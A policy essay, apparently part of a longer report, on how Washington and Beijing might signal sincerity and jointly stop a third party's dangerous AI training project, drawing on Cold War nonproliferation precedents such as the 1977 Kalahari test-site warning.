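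These numbers somewhat overstate how informative the channel is, because admitting a failure at home tests only candour. A government that shields its companies might report every accident in a state laboratory and still protect the company in the port. An alert would be informative about joint enforcement if Beijing used it to tell Washington that Chinese engineers were working on a dangerous model abroad.

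Roytburg reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, the last step in Amodei's plan, and neither can yet check whether the other is leaving anything out.

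### Where the data centres are and what the models can do

Barnett suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. This would lay the diplomatic groundwork for later verification and help each side judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic.

Satellites can already find most of the large sites, and a small number of these hold the great majority of the world's AI computing power. An insincere government would therefore give up very little by listing them, but it would risk being caught if it left others out. Suppose Beijing hides five sites, and Washington has a 30% chance of already knowing about any one of them. Washington would then have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of catching at least one omission. If Beijing hid only one site, the chance would be 30%, and probably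 less, since Beijing would choose the site Washington was least likely to have found.

A list of sites inside China would not cover the port project. To help with enforcement against third parties, each government would also have to list the foreign data centres where its companies rent computing power or supply staff. That would be a much better signal from Beijing, because if it were shielding a client, it would have to expose that client or risk being caught lying. It would also be dangerous for Beijing, because Washington could use a complete list to identify data centres to cut off under its November chip rule.

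Lists also go out of date quickly. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, if new chips went mainly to new sites, a list that was complete in January would cover only about a quarter of a country's computing power a year later. Even if the list were updated every six months, a third party could train a model between updates, since the port project needs only four months to train its model.

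Capabilities are harder to check than locations, and both governments would have reasons to misreport them. Bessent told Axios that Chinese models can be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones. Beijing might understate its progress to avoid tighter chip controls, or overstate it to attract foreign customers. A score that the other side can reproduce on its own tests would be more believable, and the two governments expect to exchange testing methods. But sharing these methods reveals little about intentions, because each side benefits from good tests whatever it plans to do.

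The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not, since Chinese developers could use the results to make their open models safer. That is a good reason to publish, but it also means that a selfish government might do so as readily as a sincere one.

### Opening the enforcement files

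The excuse that a government tried and failed becomes less believable over many cases. If Beijing showed Washington every case it had opened, what it had seized and which cases it had dropped, the record might look like this invented example.

| Who ran the project | Cases opened | Projects stopped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no ties to Beijing | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Beijing's clients | 10 | 2 | 20% |
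| All | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The overall rate of 65% is slightly better than the 60% expected earlier of a sincere government, but the second row is alarming. A government that typically stopped 60% of its clients' projects would have only about a 1% chance of doing this badly in ten cases. Clients may be harder to prosecute for innocent reasons, such as better lawyers, but those reasons would have to be strong to explain a gap this wide. A government that shields its clients would therefore readily publish the total but be very reluctant to publish the breakdown. Dropped cases matter most, because a government protects its clients by dropping the cases against them.

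A government that shields a client could also keep its record clean by never opening a case against that client. Washington could guard against this by passing on ten tips, some about Chinese companies and some not, and asking what happened with each.

Beijing seems to want something similar from Washington. CCTV's post before the September talks, which demanded proof that American rules bind American companies, also said Washington should first investigate those companies. It called for the purposes, scope and rules of the companies' "identification mechanisms" to be made public and for third parties to audit them. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already satisfies most of this. Washington used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework behind such restrictions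 exempts Chinese open-weight models, so in practice it burdens American models more.

But the framework is secret, and American accounts of it differ. The Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing, while Bessent told Axios that the government's model reviews are voluntary, though it reserves the right to intervene. A Chinese analyst cannot tell from these accounts whether Washington compelled Anthropic to act or merely asked. If Washington is sincere, it could fairly easily show that it does bind American companies by publishing the rules and the decisions. Campaigners have already sued for the framework's release, and publishing would be most convincing if Washington did it before a court ordered it to.

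Opening files is risky for honest governments too. A record of live cases could warn suspects, and a list of dropped cases might name innocent companies. American smuggling files also describe the routes that worked, which would be very useful to a Chinese buyer of banned chips.

### Intelligence about a third party

A government that hands over intelligence gives its rival something it can act on immediately. How much this reveals about the sender's intentions depends on whom the intelligence is about. If Beijing sent Washington evidence against the American distributors who sold chips to the port project, it would reveal little, because a government that enforces selectively would do the same. Evidence about a terrorist group would reveal slightly more, since a government that mainly wants to collect intelligence would rather receive it than share it. Evidence against the company that lent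 the engineers would reveal the most, because a government shielding the project could not send it without losing the model.

Governments have given each other this kind of warning before, as the Soviet Union did in 1977 when it told Washington about a suspected South African nuclear test site.

A shielder can fake even this. It might hand over the evidence three days before training ends, too late for anyone to act on it, so early evidence is worth far more than late evidence. It might also send a list of engineers that omits the important names. Washington could check by withholding the names of a few engineers it had already identified and seeing whether Beijing's list included them.

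The finished model's weights are the hardest thing to account for. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training ordinarily produces many copies on many chips. Nobody has yet found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. After the fourth month, Beijing could disclose every file it had and still be unable to show that its company had kept no copy. If Beijing handed over the evidence in the second month, while the model was unfinished, Washington would not have to rely on Beijing's word about this.

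### When checking makes a signal unnecessary

Signals help Washington work out what Beijing wants, but Washington may only need to know what Beijing has done, which it can check through verification. Verification also makes statements that are easy to make more informative, because a government is less likely to lie about its data centres if it expects inspectors.

If checking is good enough, intentions stop mattering. Suppose a shielder would gain 20 by secretly protecting a client's project and lose 30, in American cooperation, if Washington caught it in time. Cheating pays only when (1 − p) × 20 is greater than p × 30, where p is the chance of getting caught. Any inspection that catches more than 40% of violations would therefore deter it, and Washington would not need to know whether its partner was a shielder or a saint. (If the client's project were worth 120 to the shielder, inspectors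 would have to catch more than 80%.)

Inspectors could confirm that the power was off and that the engineers had gone home, but not whether Beijing had warned the company or how hard it was looking for other projects. Those parts of the promise depend on Beijing's intentions, so Washington would still need signals about them however good the inspections were.

Catching a violation also helps only if there is time to respond. In Gan's model of a pause, that time becomes too short after 18.9 months, when a follower that secretly restarted could catch up in 6.89 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. As the United States and China become more evenly matched, each can rely less on inspections to warn it in time.

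Gan finds that verified safety research by both sides would extend the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months. That is still well short of the five-year pause from 2035 that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes for the two countries in its Plan A. Signals and inspections can partly substitute for each other, because a country that trusts its rival's intentions can accept a shorter warning.

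### Why honest governments also keep secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that disclosure is risky for sincere states as well as insincere ones. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can reveal how to attack or outcompete that side. When no level of monitoring is both informative enough and safe enough, two states that would each prefer a deal will go without one.

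Iraq is one of their cases. UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Even an Iraqi government with no weapons left to hide would have had a reason to obstruct inspectors. Chinese officials presumably remember this, and would wonder whether an American inspector in a Shanghai data centre was also there to spy.

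Gan's model leaves out the danger of exposing secrets, as Gan acknowledges, because its monitoring costs include only resources such as inspectors' time. If that exposure harmed each country as much as paying for the inspections, the total cost would double, which is enough to rule out an agreement in Gan's example.

In the port project, the most immediate danger of sharing evidence is to sources. If Washington tells Beijing which engineers are in the warehouse, Chinese security services might work out who told Washington. Even if Washington sincerely wanted the project closed, it might decide that keeping an informant inside a leading Chinese AI company mattered more. Company secrets are also at risk, since an inspector who can see what a data centre is running may learn how an American company trains its models, which Washington accuses Chinese companies of trying to copy.

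Barnett answers pessimists by pointing to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent is encouraging, but nuclear forces were in some ways easier to open to inspection than large data centres are. Each side kept part of its arsenal in submarines that the other could not find, so inspectors on land did not put the whole deterrent at risk. Large data centres cannot be hidden in the same way. Barnett also expects that governments may refuse to allow tracking of the chips in their military data centres, which are the ones a rival would worry about most.

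Some secrecy may protect an agreement. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, models a state that discovers a violation of the rules against spreading nuclear weapons and must decide whether to expose it. Exposure can put pressure on the violator, but it can also convince other states that cheating is common or that a neighbour has become dangerous, and lead them to start their own weapons programmes. The state may therefore keep the violation secret to protect the rules.

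The port project could pose the same choice. If Washington announced that a start-up had nearly trained a dangerous model on smuggled chips in a rented warehouse, other start-ups would learn that it was possible. Telling only Beijing would avoid most of this risk. But if Beijing heard of ten such projects, it might conclude that the agreement was failing and quietly back one itself. A partner's silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. But a government caught hiding a client's project could also claim that it had kept quiet to protect the agreement.

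### Disclosing less, or to somebody else

Governments can reduce these drawbacks by disclosing through a neutral body. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, after it became better at protecting what it received. An AI agency could work similarly. Washington would give it the address of the warehouse and the names of the engineers, the agency's staff would confirm both, and Beijing would receive only the finding.

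By making disclosure easier, the agency should strengthen it as a signal, provided it does so by reducing the risk to informants. Sincere and insincere governments both face that risk, so removing it makes honest disclosure more likely without making deception any easier. A government shielding a client would still lose that client if it reported it through the agency.

Neither government has an obvious agency to use. Roytburg notes that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has no major Western democracies as members, and the Trump administration opposes anything resembling global governance of AI. A small technical office staffed by both governments might be more acceptable, although each would suspect the other's employees of spying.

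Cryptography would let each government commit to a list of its data centres before revealing it. Each would give the other a digital fingerprint of every entry, a short code that reveals nothing about the site but would no longer match if anyone altered the entry. If Washington later became suspicious of a warehouse, it could ask Beijing to reveal the matching entry. Beijing could then prove that it had declared the site months before, or would have to admit that it had not. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme for nuclear weapons in 2019. A government could still leave a secret site off the list, so its rival would need its own intelligence to know which sites to ask about.

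Less intrusive evidence may sometimes be enough. Barnett mentions satellite images, power supply analysis and the paper trail of chip sales as partial substitutes for inspections at sensitive sites. The port project draws so much electricity that Washington could show Beijing a commercial satellite photograph and the host state's power records without revealing its informant. Beijing could then compare the company's travel records with the dates when power use rose.

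## Joint action against a third party's AI project

After Washington and Beijing share their evidence about a dangerous project, someone still has to stop it. If each government only promised to act on its own, it could choose its own cases, and its rival would have to rely largely on its account of how hard it had tried. In a joint operation, the two would agree on the target and the date. A government that wanted to protect the company running the project could stall on a general promise for years. Stalling would be much harder if its police were due at the site on an agreed date and the other government was waiting for the engineers to leave.

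### How the superpowers policed nuclear newcomers

The closest precedent is the American and Soviet effort to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons, which led to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1968. Some scholars see the treaty as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. Others see it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two views in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most countries comply because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. The superpowers coerce the remaining countries, which is feasible only because there are so few of them.

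Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular countries, as the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich explains in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Working together spread the burden of enforcement and protected each superpower from exploitation by the other. If Washington had stopped its allies from getting nuclear weapons while Moscow helped its own get them, the United States might have been worse off than with no enforcement at all. The United States and China would face the same risk of exploitation in jointly policing AI projects.

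Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think experience changed the superpowers' minds. France became a more difficult member of NATO once it had its own bomb, and China, which first tested one in 1964, had fallen out with Moscow.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke its terms, and they found support for their predictions. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees with them about the causes but accepts that they offer abundant evidence of collusion. The superpowers worked together when they suspected a country of seeking the bomb, and they pressed reluctant countries to join the treaty.

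The best evidence of sincerity comes from cases where a superpower pressed its own friends. In 1976, for example, American pressure led South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Washington also tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. When that failed, it asked the three countries not to test or reveal their weapons. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, suspects Washington would have pressed harder if these countries had mattered less to it.

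Nuti thinks the superpowers came together because they had to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other, and that Moscow's main worry was a West German bomb. He doubts that trouble with France and China was the cause. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said the Non-Proliferation Treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension". When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help balance China. If Nuti is right, a long record of joint enforcement may be a poor guide to how a partner will act when the next target is useful to it.

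### The test site in the Kalahari, 1977

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned President Jimmy Carter that South Africa had built a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and called for "energetic efforts" to prevent the emergence of another nuclear power (National Security Archive, *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977*, 2023). A Soviet satellite had spotted the site, which had two shafts 750 feet deep, about a week earlier (History News Network, *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*). South Africa, then under white-minority rule, had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had no relations with Moscow, but the United States and France were its most important suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials.

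The Soviet news agency Tass published the accusation on 8 August. In a memo to Carter that day, Warren Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, wrote that the United States had no evidence of such a site. History News Network reports that the Americans appear to have already had similar satellite images. If so, Christopher seems not to have known what they showed.

Washington took the warning seriously but wanted to judge it for itself. In a draft reply to Brezhnev dated 10 August, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), Christopher asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout. He also objected to Moscow's public statement, because Washington had avoided public comment when it raised sensitive nuclear questions with the Soviets.

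By 13 August American officials had changed their minds. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Farley (1977) told Christopher that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, as Moscow claimed. He recommended asking France to join a demand for an inspection, and telling South Africa that a refusal would end all American nuclear cooperation. He also wanted to make sure Israel did not side with South Africa.

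The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wrote to the French foreign minister the next day. His message, in the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), mentioned that Washington was asking Moscow to do nothing for a week that might interfere. On 15 August Carter told Brezhnev privately that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a news agency summary of a *New York Times* story. Britain, France and West Germany joined the diplomatic pressure. On 19 August Vance set out the American evidence in *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (1977), and the US ambassador warned that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for relations.

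Washington then settled for promises from South Africa. American diplomats asked it to affirm that it neither had nuclear explosives nor intended to develop them, that the Kalahari facility was not a test site, and that it would not conduct nuclear tests. In its *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts*, the State Department told diplomats that the United States would take South Africa's word "at this time". South Africa agreed, but days later its finance minister claimed a right to use the country's nuclear potential for non-peaceful purposes, and the foreign minister had to repeat the assurances, as NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. faces red after nuclear warning* recounts.

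American officials doubted South Africa's assurances from the start. On 22 August 1977, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed on an assessment that no credible Western threat would stop a test once South Africa had decided on one (Brzezinski, 1977, *Information Items*). Three days later he reported that the State Department still thought the site was meant for nuclear tests. Carter mainly wanted to prevent an explosion. If the South Africans had to lie about their plans, he wrote on a memo, "Let them save face" (Pierce, 2023, *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew to a Nuclear-Armed South Africa*). Brzezinski rejected the idea of demanding that South Africa dismantle the site as "too much to ask".

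In September, Carter decided to keep watching the site and to press South Africa to join the NPT and open its uranium enrichment plant to inspectors, as Brzezinski informed Vance in *South Africa* (1977). In return, the United States would supply fuel for two French-built power reactors. South Africa never tested a weapon at the Kalahari site but kept its programme. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* reports that the country built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and that American intelligence had correctly predicted in 1977 that the weapons could be delayed but not prevented.

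### What Washington and Moscow learned

White House officials told the *New York Times* that the episode had eased relations with Moscow. They were impressed that Brezhnev had written privately and in a reasonable tone instead of simply denouncing South Africa and its Western suppliers in public. But Moscow also denounced them publicly. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) noted that Tass had accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop a nuclear bomb. Moscow radio was still attacking South Africa's "imperialist patrons" on 24 August.

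The warning was poor evidence of Soviet sincerity. South Africa was a Western partner, so a Soviet leader who only wanted to embarrass the West had almost as much reason to expose the site as one who feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppose a sincere Moscow would have sent the warning 90% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time. If Washington had put the chance that Moscow was sincere at 20%, the warning should have raised that estimate to only 22%. Washington learned more about the reliability of Soviet intelligence, because it could check the claim with its own satellites.

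Moscow could learn more from the American response, since Washington was putting pressure on a country it supplied. But Carter was already at odds with South Africa over apartheid and had campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, so he had less to lose than most presidents. Washington also behaved somewhat like a shielder by accepting promises it doubted. In *South African Nuclear Issue*, a memo sent to Christopher for Carter, Nye, Harrop and Kreisberg (1977) warned that private assurances could expose the United States to charges of complicity. The United States would look like South Africa's guarantor, and Moscow could watch the site for itself.

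The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reproduces a second message, which gives the Soviet view, and the American reply of March 1978. Moscow welcomed Washington's steps to restrain South Africa but thought the American means of doing so were "far from being exhausted". It also claimed that South Africa was building a second test site and a reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Washington replied that it had no information about either, asked for more evidence, and asked Moscow to consult it before going to the UN Security Council.

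South Africa's bombs used enriched uranium, so the warning about plutonium was probably mistaken or premature. The exchange continued, and both sides praised the talks of the previous August. Neither had given up anything that depended on the new claims being true. If two governments had already raided a warehouse together because of such a claim, they would find the mistake much harder to forgive.

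### Pirates and North Korea

China and the United States have more recently worked against the same third parties, though seldom in one operation. In December 2008 China sent warships to protect merchant ships from pirates off Somalia. The warships stayed under Chinese command and outside the American-led naval force, but officers from both navies attended meetings to coordinate the patrols. In 2012 the two navies held a joint anti-piracy exercise.

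The patrols showed that the two navies could share a sea without incident, but almost any Chinese government would have sent the ships. Pirates threatened Chinese trade and had no support in Beijing, and the patrols gave the Chinese navy experience far from home. The two navies also operated in parallel and did not rely on each other, so the American patrols would have continued if the Chinese ships had left.

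North Korea is a much harder test because China is its main trading partner and treaty ally. Between 2006 and 2017, China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons and missiles. These votes required little sacrifice from China, since it could then enforce the sanctions loosely. UN investigators repeatedly reported that ships were illicitly carrying North Korean coal into Chinese waters.

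Beijing enforced some of the sanctions. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90 percent in 2018, which is better evidence of cooperation than its votes for the sanctions. But President Trump had been threatening North Korea with war, so Beijing may have been trying to prevent a war rather than stop the weapons. From 2018 it increasingly called for sanctions relief, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, and in 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing new sanctions.

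China also fears that too much pressure would bring down the North Korean government and send refugees across the border. Such a partner might sincerely dislike the weapons and still enforce the sanctions halfheartedly, which to Washington would look much like the behavior of a shielder. In the port case, Beijing could vote for a UN resolution condemning the start-up but leave the Chinese engineers in place, so Washington would have to judge Beijing by whether it withdrew them.

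### Whose project to stop

How much Washington would learn from a joint operation depends mostly on who owns the project. The table compares the original case, in which the engineers come from a Chinese company, with two others. In one, a drug cartel with no links to either government runs the warehouse in the port. In the other, the engineers are all on loan from an American company. The table gives invented chances that each kind of Chinese government would do its full share, and assumes Washington began by thinking all five kinds equally likely.

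| Kind of government in Beijing | Cartel's project | American company's project | Chinese company's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere partner | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Shielder | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Selective enforcer | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Free-rider | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Collector | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| **Washington's trust if Beijing does its share (20% before)** | **23%** | **21%** | **50%** |

Helping against the cartel is mainly evidence that Beijing is not a free-rider, and only if the work is expensive. Helping against the American company is hardly evidence of sincerity, since a selective enforcer would be keener to help than a sincere partner. Moscow was in this position over South Africa. Only help against the Chinese company's project would change Washington's mind much, because three of the four insincere types of partner would nearly always protect it. Washington's remaining doubt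 would mostly be about whether Beijing is a collector. If Beijing did not do its share, Washington's trust would fall to about 11%.

Beijing, by contrast, would learn most about Washington from action against the American company's project and very little from action against its own company's. A series of operations against Chinese clients would therefore reassure only Washington. The original port project is unusual because both governments would have to disappoint a friend, Beijing its company and Washington the host state. That makes it a hard first case but a good one for building trust on both sides.

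Acting against one client still does not prove that a state is not shielding others, because it may give up a less valuable client to protect a more valuable one. For example, Beijing might value the port project at 5 and a secret project elsewhere at 60. If Washington remains suspicious, it will probably search hard for other Chinese-backed projects, and the secret one has a 30% chance of surviving. If Beijing closes the port project, Washington relaxes and the chance rises to 50%. Beijing gives up 5 and gains an expected 12 (20% of 60).

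The Carter administration's record shows how a government can treat two partners differently without planning any deception. It pressed South Africa over its nuclear programme in 1977, but played down its objections to Pakistan's programme when it wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The administration's treatment of South Africa was therefore a poor guide to how it would treat Pakistan.

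Washington could make such a sacrifice less useful to a shielder by choosing the target itself from a list of suspected Chinese-backed projects and letting Beijing choose an American-backed one in return. It could also monitor what happened afterwards. If the engineers from the port turned up two months later at another unlicensed data centre, Beijing had probably moved the work rather than ended it.

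### Running a joint interdiction

The two governments would first have to exchange enough evidence for each to check the claim itself. In 1977 Moscow gave Washington coordinates and a description of the site, and Washington took about five days to decide that Moscow was probably right. Satellites could find the warehouse in the port and measure its heat, but could not show whether the computers inside were training a model to attack power grids or one to translate contracts. To learn that, the governments would need an informant, records from the cloud software or a look inside. If the government with the best evidence held it back to protect a source, the other would have to act on trust or refuse to act.

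The United States and China would then have to agree on what the evidence showed. Even allies found this awkward over South Africa. According to another State Department cable, *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), the British did not plan to present evidence of a weapons programme as their own when they approached the South Africans, while the French referred to evidence supplied by the United States. Some eight months after the discovery, American analysts wrote in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain" what South Africa was doing.

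The rule for deciding that a project is dangerous matters as much as the evidence. Suppose each government would recognise a dangerous project 80% of the time and wrongly condemn a harmless one 10% of the time, and that their mistakes were independent. If both had to agree before acting, they would stop 64% of dangerous projects and 1% of harmless ones. If either could act alone, they would stop 96% of dangerous projects but also 19% of harmless ones. Governments that distrust each other would presumably insist that both agree. A government that wanted to shield a project could then block action by declaring the evidence unconvincing, so the two would do better to settle the standard of proof before they had a case.

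After the finding, each government would do what the other could not. In 1977, Western governments applied all the pressure on South Africa because Moscow had no relations with it. In the port case, Beijing would recall the engineers and search the company's servers in China. Washington would persuade the host state to cut the power and let the police in, and would stop the distributors from sending more chips. If each of these five tasks had an independent 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 59% of the time. Honest partners could therefore easily fail, and their chance of success would be close to the 60% assumed earlier for a sincere government.

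The tasks would also have to happen at nearly the same time. Farley worried that South Africa might disguise or alter the Kalahari facility if it had time. The start-up could move much faster, because it could copy an unfinished model to a portable drive and leave. Asking it for an inspection, as Farley proposed for the Kalahari, would probably be a mistake. Beijing and Washington would have to act before the start-up knew it was under suspicion, so either government could ruin the operation by calling to warn it.

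Finally, the two governments would have to decide what to tell the public. Brezhnev's private message was useful to Carter, but the Tass report published soon afterwards annoyed Carter's officials. Secrecy would let the Chinese company withdraw without disgrace and let the host state pretend that the power cut was a technical fault. It would also spare Beijing anger at home, which would be weak evidence of sincerity anyway. But a secret operation is easier to fake, because Beijing could quietly compensate the company or let it resume the work under another name. As a compromise, the governments could act in secret and publish an account a few months later, having committed in advance to the same description of what happened and who was responsible.

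### Operations that go wrong

A failed operation would damage trust even if both governments had been honest. At the failure rates assumed earlier for the port case, success would raise trust from 20% to 60%, and failure would lower it to 10%. At 10%, the range of useful first steps in Kydd's model is so narrow that the two governments might never find a suitable second case. They could gain a lot from a first operation, but they should not attempt it with a plan that depends on luck.

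Mistakes that hurt somebody would be worse. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had the wrong address. Beijing rejected this explanation and suspended several dialogues with the United States, including one on arms control. If a raid on the port killed a Chinese engineer who had stayed behind, an honest explanation might convince nobody in Beijing.

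Even a successful operation can destroy trust if the burden falls mostly on one side. Suppose four of the first five targets have Chinese backers. If Chinese-backed and American-backed projects were equally likely to be targeted, at least four of five would be Chinese-backed about 19% of the time, so this would be weak evidence of bias against China. Eight or more out of ten would be stronger evidence, since that would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. Even then, there might be an innocent explanation. American export controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to look for computing power abroad, so they may back more of the suspicious projects. Pairing each Chinese-backed target with an American-backed one would avoid a dispute over the imbalance, if there were enough projects of both kinds.

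### Shared interest without trust

Joint action may not require trust. The Quincy Institute argues that nuclear cooperation can succeed only when it serves each country's interest, and notes that the great powers reached many agreements while intensely distrustful of each other. Moscow supported the NPT because it feared a West German bomb, and it warned Carter about a country it already opposed. On this view, Washington and Beijing should forgo costly signals and look for third-party projects they both fear.

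Neither government needs reassurance about the cartel's project, because their shared interest in stopping it is obvious. But when a Chinese company stands to gain, doubting Beijing's sincerity means doubting whether it shares that interest. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers also shared an interest, yet each still had to guard against exploitation by the other.

The Kalahari case needed little trust because Washington could check the Soviet warning within days and would have lost little if the warning had been false. Joint enforcement would need more trust because neither government can observe the other's enforcement effort as easily as Washington could observe a test site in the desert.

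Interests also change. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether a rising China would want to work with the United States against proliferators as the Soviet Union had, and the record on North Korea since then is not encouraging. Russia supported sanctions on North Korea for years, then turned against them once it depended on North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. Beijing might likewise fear the model in the port during training but find it useful once a Chinese company had a copy.
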